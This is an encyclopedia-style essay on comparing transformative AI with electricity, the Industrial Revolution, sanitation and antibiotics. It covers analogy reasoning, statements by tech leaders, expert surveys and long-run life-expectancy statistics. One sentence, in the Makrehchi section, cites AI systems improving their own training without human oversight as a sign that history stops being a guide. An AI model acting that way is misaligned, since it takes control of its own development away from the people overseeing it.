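# Sanitation, antibiotics, electrification and other past technologies as analogies for transformative AI

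## Background: transformative AI, life expectancy and how a historical analogy works

A historical analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a comparison with an earlier technology or period of change that people use to predict what AI will do. The most common choices are electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Sanitation (clean water and sewers) and antibiotics (drugs against bacteria) come up less often, mostly in discussions of health. Some people use these comparisons to show that an enormous change is possible, while others use them to estimate how many years it might take, who will lose work, or what rules a government should write. The terms come from economics, demography and philosophy, and some of them are easy to misread, starting with "transformative AI".

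### Transformative AI

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American funder whose causes include work on the risks of AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines it as AI that sets off a change in human life at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose those two because he thought they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Because the definition depends on effects, a system that lacks many human abilities would still qualify if its effects were large enough.

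Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgment, and he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. First, it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that people later credit with a transition of that size. Second, it could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Third, a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition. The second condition concerns what AI can do, so a system could meet it before any firm has used it, whereas the rough definition requires the world to have changed.

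In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change it describes. He thought the mistake understandable, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar and typically refers to something far smaller. To convey the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than any other on the charts, including those associated with the Black Death, the world wars and the later "industrial revolutions" to which historians usually assign electrification. By these charts, a person who calls AI the next electricity is forecasting something well short of transformative AI.

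Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing three levels. They call AI "narrowly transformative" if it causes practically irreversible change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war. They call it "transformative" if it causes irreversible change across most of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. They call it "radically transformative" if the change is on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for this top level, so the term has different meanings in the two literatures.

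Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also noticed that the agricultural and industrial revolutions are difficult to use as analogies because neither resulted from a single technology. Economic historians do not agree that the steam engine alone caused the Industrial Revolution, which seems to have resulted from clusters of technologies, possibly together with other social changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still think that one technology may have started each revolution (the domestication of plants, and later steam power). They add that AI might be a cluster by itself, since one underlying method yields language processing, computer vision and robotics, but they do not test this conjecture.

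### General purpose technologies

The economists' idea of a general purpose technology, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg developed in the 1990s, falls somewhere between an ordinary invention and a revolution. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the three usual features of such a technology: it is used in many industries, it keeps improving, and it works together with other innovations that it helps to bring about. Electricity is the standard example. Factories, homes and telegraph offices all used it, generators and motors improved for decades, and it made light bulbs and telephones possible.

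The same survey finds all three marks in AI, and many economists would agree. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that a general purpose technology need not change the broad measures of human well-being, and that electricity, though widely used, does not appear to have changed them as the Industrial Revolution did.

Economists shorten "general-purpose technology" to "GPT", which is also the name of a family of language models. The full term is easy to confuse with "general-purpose AI", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for a model that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text and operating a computer. "General" there describes the range of one system's abilities, whereas economists use it to describe how much of the economy uses the technology. A very capable model that nobody had adopted would not yet count as a general-purpose technology.

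Sanitation and antibiotics do not fit the idea well, because a sewer does one job and an antibiotic acts on bacteria. They are important for their effect on death rates rather than across industries, and death rates are usually summarized as life expectancy.

### Life expectancy at birth

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which a group of newborns would die if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. The World Bank's *What does "life expectancy at birth" really mean?* describes the calculation, which starts with an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns and applies to them, age by age, the death rates that the population recorded in that year. If people in an age group spanning *n* years die at a rate of *m* per person per year, the share who die within it is about 1 − e^(−nm). At a rate of 1 per cent a year, for example, 4.9 per cent die over five years. Life expectancy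 is the total number of years that the 100,000 live, divided by 100,000.

Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) gives Japan's life expectancy in 2005 as 82.3 years. This does not forecast the lifespan of a Japanese baby born that year, who will probably live longer than that and longer than the 84.6 years that life expectancy had reached by 2019 as death rates fell. The gap between life expectancy and actual lifespans can be far wider in a bad year. The CDC's *Life Expectancy in the U.S., 1900-2018* (2020) shows that US life expectancy at birth fell from 50.9 years in 1917 to 39.1 in 1918, the year of the influenza pandemic, and then rose by 15.6 years in 1919. Babies born in 1918 faced pandemic death rates for a year or two rather than a lifetime. The World Health Organization estimates current world life expectancy at 73.3 years for 2023, slightly below the 73.4 of 2019, according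 to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026).

Life expectancy is also very sensitive to deaths in infancy, which matters a good deal for sanitation and antibiotics. Suppose 20 of every 100 newborns die almost at once and the other 80 live to 70. Life expectancy is then 56. A technology that halves the infant deaths raises it to 63, even though adults live no longer than before. A technology that gives every adult five more years but saves no infants raises it only to 60. In this example, saving infants can raise life expectancy no higher than 70, and any further rise has to come from longer adult lives. Rich countries are close to the point where saving infants can add no more. Our World in Data reports that more than 95 per cent of people born in England and Wales today can expect to live past 50, against fewer than half of those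 born in 1851.

### How an argument from analogy runs

Philosophers call the known case in an analogy the source and the case they want to predict the target. Here electrification or clean water is the source and AI is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a general form of the argument, and with the causal step written out it looks like this:

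1. The source had property P.
2. In the source, P caused effect E.
3. The target shares P.
4. So expect E in the target.

Suppose, for instance, that the benefits of electricity came slowly because factories had to reorganise around it. If firms must also reorganise around AI, its benefits should come slowly too.

Such an argument can fail because P did not cause E. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they were inhabited. But nobody had shown that having a moon or turning on an axis produces life, so even many such similarities were weak evidence.

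An analogy can also fail because the target lacks P. Physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Similarly, if clean water raised life expectancy mainly by saving infants, a new technology could not produce a similar gain in a country where almost no infants die, however good the technology is.

Finally, the target may have some further property that blocks E. A resemblance can weaken the argument when the shared feature is a hindrance. For example, microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, and scientists have taken this as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it is colder. But cold works against life, so the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was probably a better place for it.

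Counting similarities is therefore a poor method, and nobody has found a formula to replace it. The philosopher John Norton holds that no universal rule for analogical inference exists and that each argument depends on local facts, which people have to investigate case by case. The philosopher Paul Bartha offers a looser guide with two conditions. The source must show a clear connection between the known similarity and the predicted effect, and no critical difference may prevent the same connection from holding in the target.

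An analogy can be useful without a known cause if its prediction can be tested. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory agreed in a dozen other respects. He had no causal theory linking those respects to the attraction, but he could test the prediction, and he ended his list of similarities with "Let the experiment be made." Someone forecasting the effects of transformative AI cannot run the experiment first, so they depend much more on knowing why a past technology had the effects it did.

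How strong an analogy must be depends on its purpose. The Encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from arguments that only show it deserves to be taken seriously. Karnofsky's use of history is the second kind. He wrote that because two such transitions have happened in about 10,000 years, it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. A weak analogy is enough to support that conclusion. Predicting a date or a growth rate takes a much stronger one, and there are hardly any past cases of the largest changes to learn from.

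### Four predictions from one source

People use historical analogies to predict how large AI's effects will be, how fast they will come, who will gain or lose, and how well societies can manage the dangers. A past technology, such as electricity, may be useful for predicting one of these and worthless for another.

Historical analogies are most useful for judging how quickly a technology will have its effects. David (1989) used the dynamo, the early electric generator, to consider how long computers might take to change living standards and the organisation of the economy. His comparison relied on the need for complementary investment, meaning the other things that people must build, learn or reorganise before a technology pays off. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises similar later work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which a new general purpose technology may at first look weak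 in productivity statistics because firms have to redesign their processes before the gains show. AI plausibly needs complementary investment too.

AI does not share all of electricity's sources of delay. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that earlier revolutions began in particular sectors and regions, while AI is spreading through nearly all industries at once over existing digital networks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise thought that AI could match electricity's impact in much less time because it can use existing information technology. Electricity, by contrast, required power companies to run a wire to every building. Its history is therefore a fair guide to how long reorganisation takes, but a bad guide to how long AI takes to reach users.

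Electricity is a poor analogy for the size of AI's effects, at least for anyone who expects AI to be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, since electricity did not meet that standard. The analogy can still support the weaker claim that one technology may affect most areas of life.

For distribution, how well the analogy fits depends on how much work AI automates and how quickly. When earlier general purpose technologies automated some tasks, entrepreneurs found new work for the people who had done them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warned that a rapid rise of AI may make this difficult. If AI meets Karnofsky's condition about wages, electrification offers no example of what would follow, because electric motors took over particular physical tasks and never most paid work.

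Electricity is weakest as an analogy for AI's dangers. It can kill by shock or fire, but the harm is local and people understand its cause. Researchers who worry about catastrophe tend to use other analogies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work and finds that they often justify the nuclear comparison by the magnitude of the potential harm. That comparison is also flawed, because AI is software and not a physical material, it is progressing faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments led at the start of the nuclear age. *The Agentic Economy* adds that AI, unlike electricity and all other earlier general purpose technologies, can itself take part in preparing, carrying out, monitoring and checking economic activity.

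### Structural and contingent consequences

Even where a past technology caused an effect, the effect may have depended on circumstances that will not apply to AI. In the Google Research workshop paper *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) distinguish a technology's structural consequences, which follow from how it works, from its contingent ones, which depend on institutions and on choices that people could have made differently.

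Qadri and colleagues use the printing press as their example. A press turns out thousands of identical copies, so using one inevitably ended the drift and error of hand-copying. The split in the Catholic Church, however, also depended on movements to translate religious texts into everyday languages and on local princes who protected the reformers. Under other rulers, the press might have had different religious effects. A person who says that AI will be "like the printing press" could mean that its effects will follow from the technology itself, that they will depend on social and political conditions, or simply that AI will be important. These three claims call for quite different policies. Qadri and colleagues call comparisons that don't specify which is meant "gestalt analogies".

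They also ask forecasters to specify where in human activity a technology acts. The telegraph shortened the time between an event and news reports of it, and in commodity markets the same mechanism reorganised trading and gave rise to modern financial speculation. "The effect of the telegraph" is therefore too vague to use as an analogy.

Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between structural and contingent can be disputed. They treat the opacity of generative AI (software that produces text or images) as structural, because no one can trace an output back through training the way a reader can trace a signed encyclopedia entry to its writer. But they also ask whether it might be contingent, the result of decisions not to publish training data or invest in methods for inspecting models. Their paper is conceptual and contains no measurements that could settle such cases. They do explain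 why effects that reached everyone who used a technology are safer to project than effects that varied from country to country.

Together with the conditions on analogy, this gives a test for any claim that AI will repeat the past. Did the technology cause the effect, and by what mechanism? Does AI share that mechanism, with nothing in the way? Historians and economists can best establish cause with a natural experiment, a study that uses an uneven or sudden change in the world in place of random assignment, such as cities starting to filter their water in different years. Such a study may also reveal the mechanism, for example if deaths fell only from waterborne diseases. Showing that an AI system can do anything comparable requires separate evidence about AI.

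## Statements and surveys: who compares AI with what

Public comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are usually short, often a single sentence in a speech or an interview. Speakers seldom explain which feature of the old technology AI shares, so listeners must infer from context whether the prediction is about size, speed, distribution or manageability. Many speakers also run AI companies or have a policy to promote, and comparing AI with electricity helps those who sell it.

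### Electricity and fire

On 25 January 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a talk at Stanford called "Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity". According to Lynch (2017), Ng said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier, and that he had a hard time thinking of an industry AI would not transform "in the next several years". He noted that AI was already used in web search, advertising and decisions on bank loans. These examples are fair support for a claim about breadth, but the history of electricity doesn't support his timeline, because electricity took decades to change industry. Ng also said that two shortages were slowing AI down, one of data and one of people who could adapt AI to a particular business. Overcoming them requires complementary investments, which could have supported a slower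 forecast.

Ng expected AI to compete directly with many workers, and he compared this to the automation of agriculture, which he said had led the United States to build its modern system of schools and universities. He wanted the government to respond to AI similarly, by paying unemployed people to study. He gave no historical comparison for the dangers of AI itself, and likened worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

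Ng repeated the comparison in *AI is the New Electricity*, a later talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as founder and chief executive of deeplearning.ai, an AI education company. He offered to explain how AI could transform the listeners' organisations. His business benefits if firms believe him, which is a reason to look for independent evidence but does not make him wrong.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, called AI "more profound than electricity or fire" at the Davos meeting on 24 January 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He used almost the same words at a town hall in San Francisco around that time, and Gizmodo (2018) objected that the servers that run AI need electricity. He repeated the claim on American television in April 2023, giving as his reason that AI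 "gets to the essence of what intelligence is" (Fortune, 2023). That reason is about AI itself and doesn't draw on the history of fire. The claim is also hard to disprove, because "profound" has no unit.

Pichai also made more specific comparisons at Davos. Growing up in India, he waited five years for a telephone that then changed his family's life, and he expected AI to bring similar benefits. To address the risks of AI, he wanted international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement. Google had much to gain from public enthusiasm for AI. Gizmodo noted that the technology was at the heart of Google's business and had been a large part of its sales pitch for phones.

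### The Industrial Revolution

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told The Guardian that the change from AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution "and maybe 10 times faster" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*). He repeated this in a conversation at Stanford (transcript published in June; McDowell, 2026). He said there that the change would take about a decade instead of a century, making it a hundred times the Industrial Revolution in all, and that even this was probably an underestimate. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas) by about 2030.

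Hassabis did not say what he was measuring. If, for illustration, he meant income, and industrialisation tripled output per person in a century, then output per person grew by 1.1 per cent a year. The same tripling in a decade would require growth of almost 12 per cent a year. If the gain were also ten times as large, output per person would rise 21-fold in the decade, or about 36 per cent a year. No large economy has grown nearly that fast for so long. Hassabis may have meant something broader than income, since he spoke of a new era for humanity and a world without scarcity. He told the Stanford audience that economists astonish him by asking where AI appears in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all that an economy produces).

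Hassabis suspected that some of his peers had ulterior motives for what they said about AI, such as raising money. He could be suspected of the same, but much of what he said would not help sell AI. He thought the public was right to be concerned, called for regulation that could adapt quickly, and said he would have preferred to build AGI more slowly in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution mainly to persuade people to prepare.

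In January 2026 the US President's Council of Economic Advisers also compared AI with industrialisation, but made a different prediction. It wrote in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that most economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries until the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The Council saw clear leaders emerging in AI investment, performance and adoption too. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reported the Council's view that AI could significantly raise the GDP of countries that embrace it.

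This prediction is about distribution between nations, and it also serves the administration's goal of American dominance in AI through deregulation, new infrastructure and technology exports. Historians still argue over how much of the original divergence came from machines and how much from coal, colonies and political institutions. If much of it came from those other factors, early adoption alone may not put a country ahead.

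Pope Leo XIV was more concerned with distribution within societies. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is dated 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of workers in the industrial age. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the new letter presents AI as the start of another industrial revolution, a cognitive one, and asks for guardrails so that AI eases poverty and inequality and technology companies do not hold too much power. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) drew out the parallel between the two popes in *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love*. The Church has no AI product to sell, but the comparison puts its own long-standing social teaching at the centre of the debate. Leo's use of history assumes only that a large change in work can hurt workers if nobody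 protects them, and it needs no forecast of growth.

| Speaker | Date | Compared with | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | January 2017 | Electricity | Size: AI changes almost every industry |
| Andrew Ng | January 2017 | Automation of farming | Distribution: workers lose jobs and need new education |
| Sundar Pichai | January 2018, April 2023 | Fire and electricity | Size: larger than either |
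| Demis Hassabis | August 2025, June 2026 | Industrial Revolution | Size and speed: ten times each |
| White House economists | January 2026 | Industrial Revolution | Distribution: leading countries pull ahead |
| Pope Leo XIV | May 2026 | Industrial Revolution | Distribution and manageability: inequality grows without guardrails |

### How the steam engine came back

People have not always compared computers and AI with steam power. *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power* (Simos, Konstantis and colleagues, 2022) examines about 100 articles on computers, automation and AI published between the early 1960s and 2020 in *Science*, *Nature*, *Scientific American*, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Up to the 1980s, most writers thought that computers were ending the industrial age. They wrote about a "post-industrial society", an idea associated with the sociologist Daniel Bell, in which services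 and information would matter more than manufacturing and class conflict would fade.

Some of these writers expected very large changes in how people lived. One predicted in 1963 that automatic factories could let everyone live like lords on a 15-hour working week, but he thought automation could prosper only under socialism. In 1976 *The New York Times* used the example of Sweden to ask whether workers should share in profits or take power from management. Expectations were lower by the late 1980s. A 1987 article in the same newspaper argued that the country was only passing from one kind of industrial society to another, and a 1989 headline declared the post-industrial era over.

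Industrial comparisons returned in the 2010s with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The study's title comes from an article in *Science*, whose author wrote that AI would help people with intellectual labour as steam had helped them with manual labour. Writers mostly used the comparison to reassure. In 2014 the investor Marc Andreessen told *The New York Times* that most people had jobs that did not exist 100 years earlier, and that the same would be true 100 years later. A minority disagreed. The economist Lawrence Summers said he no longer believed automation would always create new jobs, and the editors of *Scientific American* pointed out that productivity had kept rising in recent decades while workers' incomes stagnated or fell.

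Simos and colleagues side with the minority. They object that a new job may be worse than the old one, and that calling AI "another industrial revolution" plays down what is different about it. Their politics shape their categories (they label the reassuring articles "neoliberal"), they read only English-language publications, and they cite about a third of the articles they examined. Their study is therefore better evidence that a change occurred than of how common each view was. Within about 50 years, writers went from treating automation as an escape from the industrial age to treating it as a repetition of that age, and in both periods they were arguing about work. Hassabis has since used the Industrial Revolution to warn that AI will be disruptive, while Andreessen drew the opposite lesson from it.

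### Language, nuclear weapons and computing

*Closer to Language than Steam*, by the engineers Fang, Tao and Li, argues that writing, the printing press and language itself are better analogies for AI than steam, because AI works on words and knowledge while steam worked on matter. Writing let people store memories outside their heads, and printing made copies cheap. AI can also produce new text and analysis from what people have stored. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates worries that writing will destroy memory, and the engineers take the later success of literacy as a sign that people can gain from handing over mental work.

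They also express the idea as an equation, in which cognitive productivity *P* depends on human capacity *C*, accessible knowledge *K* and effort *E*:

*P* = *A* · *C*^α · *K*^β · *E*^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

The constant *A* stands for the efficiency of institutions and technology. Writing and printing raised accessible knowledge, *K*. AI multiplies capacity, *C*, by a factor η_C and effort, *E*, by a factor η_E, so productivity rises by a factor of η_C^α · η_E^γ. If each of the three exponents is 1/3 and AI doubles both capacity and effort, productivity rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59 per cent. A writing system that doubled accessible knowledge would raise productivity by about 26 per cent.

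These numbers only illustrate the formula, because Fang, Tao and Li do not estimate the exponents from data. They call the change a revolution once the gain passes a threshold, which they do not specify. The formula does not favour language over steam as an analogy, since a similar equation could describe a machine that multiplies muscle power. They also call AI a "steam engine of the mind" in the same paper, so they disagree with those who compare AI with steam less than their title suggests. Their strongest point is about where AI will have its effects, since anyone who compares AI with writing will look for them in schools, offices and laboratories before factories.

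Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with a different precedent for each question. He uses nuclear technology for risk, because failures could be catastrophic and irreversible, and the Industrial Revolution for effects on work and productivity. He uses the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, which reached users widely while a few firms controlled production, for the way AI spreads. He avoids the mistake of using one technology for every question, but he lists the parallels without testing whether the same causes operate in each pair.

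Makrehchi then considers seven past upheavals, including the invention of writing, the Black Death and the arrival of nuclear weapons. He thinks none was a true singularity, a break after which the old rules no longer apply, because societies eventually absorbed them all. But only surviving societies can draw up such a list, so it would look much the same whether catastrophe had been unlikely or people had been lucky. Makrehchi allows that AI could bring such a break and proposes ways to detect one. Historical patterns would become a poor guide, for instance, if AI systems improved their own training without human oversight, if audits stopped reducing harm, or if AI overwhelmed labour markets, schools and courts within months when they need years to adapt.

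### The missing comparisons with clean water and medicine

People rarely compare AI to sanitation, antibiotics or vaccines. None of the statements in the table does, and none of Makrehchi's seven upheavals is a medical or sanitary advance. Qadri and colleagues list the printing press, electricity and steam as the comparisons that scholars and policymakers make. Simos and colleagues do quote Garvey, another historian of AI, who thought that AI might soon be as taken for granted as running water or electricity. He meant that AI would be everywhere, and did not mention the deaths that clean water prevented.

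Health comes up in the debate mainly as something AI will improve. Hassabis spoke at Stanford of solving all disease. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could double the human lifespan, and he cites the whole twentieth-century rise in life expectancy rather than any one cause of it. The preference for electricity as a comparison makes sense for people who want to convey how much of the economy AI will affect, but it is less helpful to those who promise longer lives, because power stations and steam engines are an indirect guide to what reduces death rates.

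### The technological Richter scale

Surveys are more informative than speeches because many people answer the same question with a number. The best source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results.

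The panel used the American statistician Nate Silver's ten-level "technological Richter scale", on which levels 6 to 10 are named for roughly how often such technologies appear. Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the video recorder, and level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of human beings.

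On average, the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10, which leaves 30 per cent for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave similar averages of 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. These figures are averages of individuals' probabilities, so the 35 per cent is not the share of experts who think AI will be the next electricity.

The top two levels add up to another 35 per cent, which is roughly the experts' probability that AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense by 2040. The match is loose because the 2025 round's examples for level 9 included the printing press as well as the Industrial Revolution, and a change the size of the printing press would probably fall short of his definition. The question also leaves out any transformation after 2040.

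Most of the recent movement was towards electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the probability experts gave to level 8 or above rose from 63 to 70 per cent, and to level 9 or above from 32 to 35 per cent. The panel's membership may have changed between rounds, but the Forecasting Research Institute also compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Still, 74 per cent of the participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one. The general public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

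The panel's answers about AGI don't fit well with its answers on Silver's scale. AGI here meant a system that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all the tasks of every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25 per cent chance that it will have arrived by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20 per cent, well below the 35 per cent for an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure comes from medians and the second from averages. Some experts may believe that AI could match agriculture's effect without outperforming professionals in every occupation. People may also choose a level on Silver's scale more freely than they forecast a defined event.

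The scale measures size only, so a catastrophe and a golden age could both reach level 10. In the survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, against 42 per cent of the public. About two thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

One early sign of how well the panel forecasts is its prediction of a measure from METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of the software tasks AI can complete. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 an AI system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts were probably too cautious about software, but that does not show whether they are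 too cautious about the effects on society, which also depend on people putting the software to use.

A panel like this is good evidence of what informed people believe, how much they disagree and how they react to news. It can't establish that AI resembles electricity, because the panelists have the same historical record as everyone else and can't observe 2040. They may also agree partly because they have all read the same speeches and articles.

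### What economists expect

Economists are more cautious about growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the survey. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave 47 per cent to a moderate scenario that would still be a large advance on present systems. Yet they forecast long-run growth of 2.5 per cent a year, near the existing trend.

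Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year. US growth last exceeded that rate over a ten-year period from 1992 to 2001. By 2050 the difference would make the economy 25 per cent larger, a large gain but far short of an industrial revolution. The economists expected larger changes in who works and who owns wealth. In the rapid scenario they put the share of adults in the labour force at 55 per cent in 2050, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. They expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. They were very unsure about growth, with an 80 per cent range for 2050 of 1 to 7 per cent a year.

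In their written reasons, some respondents pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they had spread, and they expected the same of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor develop a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. This is a proper argument from analogy, because the need for complementary investment explains the delay. Others noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That argument is weaker, because an observer in 1700 could have made it against the growth that industrial countries later came to regard as normal. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs, which would not depend in the same way on each firm reorganising.

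Hassabis uses the Industrial Revolution to convey how large the final change will be, while the economists use electrification and the computer to estimate how long a new technology takes to affect GDP. Both could be right if AI's effects are large and slow to arrive, but not if they must arrive within the decade he expects. On policy, the economists were closer to Ng. About 72 per cent supported retraining workers whose jobs are at risk, although they gave the policy only a 10 per cent chance of adoption and expected it to add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

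### How people rank the past technologies

People also disagree about which past technologies mattered most, and their answers depend on what they are asked. In 2007 the *British Medical Journal* asked its readers to choose the greatest medical milestone since 1840, the year of its first issue. More than 11,000 people voted on a shortlist of 15. The "sanitary revolution" of clean water and sewage disposal came first with about 16 per cent of the votes, narrowly ahead of antibiotics and anaesthesia.

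In 2000, the US National Academy of Engineering published a list of the twentieth century's greatest engineering achievements, judged by their effect on quality of life. Electrification came first, the car second, water supply fourth and health technologies sixteenth. This ranking resembles the choices of people who compare AI with past technologies, many of whom are engineers.

Both exercises recorded opinions and measured nothing about the technologies. Readers of a medical journal voted on medical milestones, and engineers ranked engineering achievements. The narrow margin in the medical poll also depended on how the editors divided the entries. They counted clean water and sewers as one milestone but made germ theory, which explains why both sanitation and antibiotics work, a separate entry that drew its own votes.

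## Long-run statistics on life expectancy, income and energy

Long-run statistics can show how much life changed, whereas polls record which technologies people admire. These statistics are the main evidence that the Industrial Revolution mattered more than everything else in recorded history. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Muehlhauser compiled the charts that he later used to convey the scale of transformative AI. He finished the study as a personal project and offered its conclusions as his own guesses.

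### Six measures since 1000 BCE

Muehlhauser listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him, then looked for a measure of each that scholars had estimated back to about 1000 BCE. He found nothing usable for happiness or the quality of people's relationships. He thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but dropped it because forms of bondage differed so much between cultures and the data do not exist. He ended up with six measures.

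| Measure | Why he chose it | Basis of the early figures |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | It combines the effects of hunger, disease, violence and accidents | A slowly rising line for historians' range of 25 to 30 years |
| Output (GDP) per person | It measures command over goods and services, and pays for health and schooling | Estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong |
| Share of people in extreme poverty (under $1 a day) | Extra money matters most to the poorest | An assumed, slowly changing line; estimates start in 1820 |
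| Energy capture per person | Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris for the leading regions of West and East |
| War-making capacity | It stands in for technology in general | Morris's scores for the same regions |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Democracies respond more to their citizens | Zero for every year before 1800, when the dataset starts |

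War-making capacity is the oddest choice of measure. Muehlhauser reasoned that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can move people and goods just as quickly, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably mass-produce fertiliser and penicillin. Historians also have unusually good records of wars. Morris gave the West 250 points for the year 2000 and scored every military system before 1600 below 0.2. His energy figures cover food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day.

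All six lines stay nearly flat for 28 centuries, then bend sharply soon after 1800. Muehlhauser estimates that world life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years before industrialisation, and that by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. DeLong's figures for world output per person stay between 90 and 200 dollars (at 1990 prices) until 1800, then reach 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

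The charts are better evidence of how much changed than of which technologies caused it. Our World in Data, which Muehlhauser quotes, estimates that world life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900 and is now approaching 70, so it was below 35 in 1900. About 30 of the 36 years of added life expectancy therefore came in the twentieth century, and so did more than nine tenths of the rise in output per person. Most of the spread of electricity and the whole history of antibiotics also fall in that century. A forecaster who calls electricity minor beside the Industrial Revolution may be crediting the earlier event with gains that later technologies helped to produce.

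Muehlhauser used a universal cure for cancer as an example for comparing possible future developments by size. Estimates from 2008 suggest that such a cure would add only 2.83 years to US life expectancy, about a thirteenth of the world's gain since industrialisation. The average gain elsewhere would be smaller, because more people in poorer countries die of other causes before reaching the ages at which cancer is common.

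The average gain of 2.83 years from curing cancer seems low because most people who die of cancer are old, and someone who survives it at 75 soon faces heart disease, stroke or dementia. If a quarter of Americans would otherwise die of cancer, that average means about 11 extra years for each person saved, whereas a child saved from a fatal infection may gain 70. Muehlhauser thought that AI able to automate most human labour would very probably matter far more than the cure, but he was comparing a calculated gain with a guess, because he had no estimate of AI's effects.

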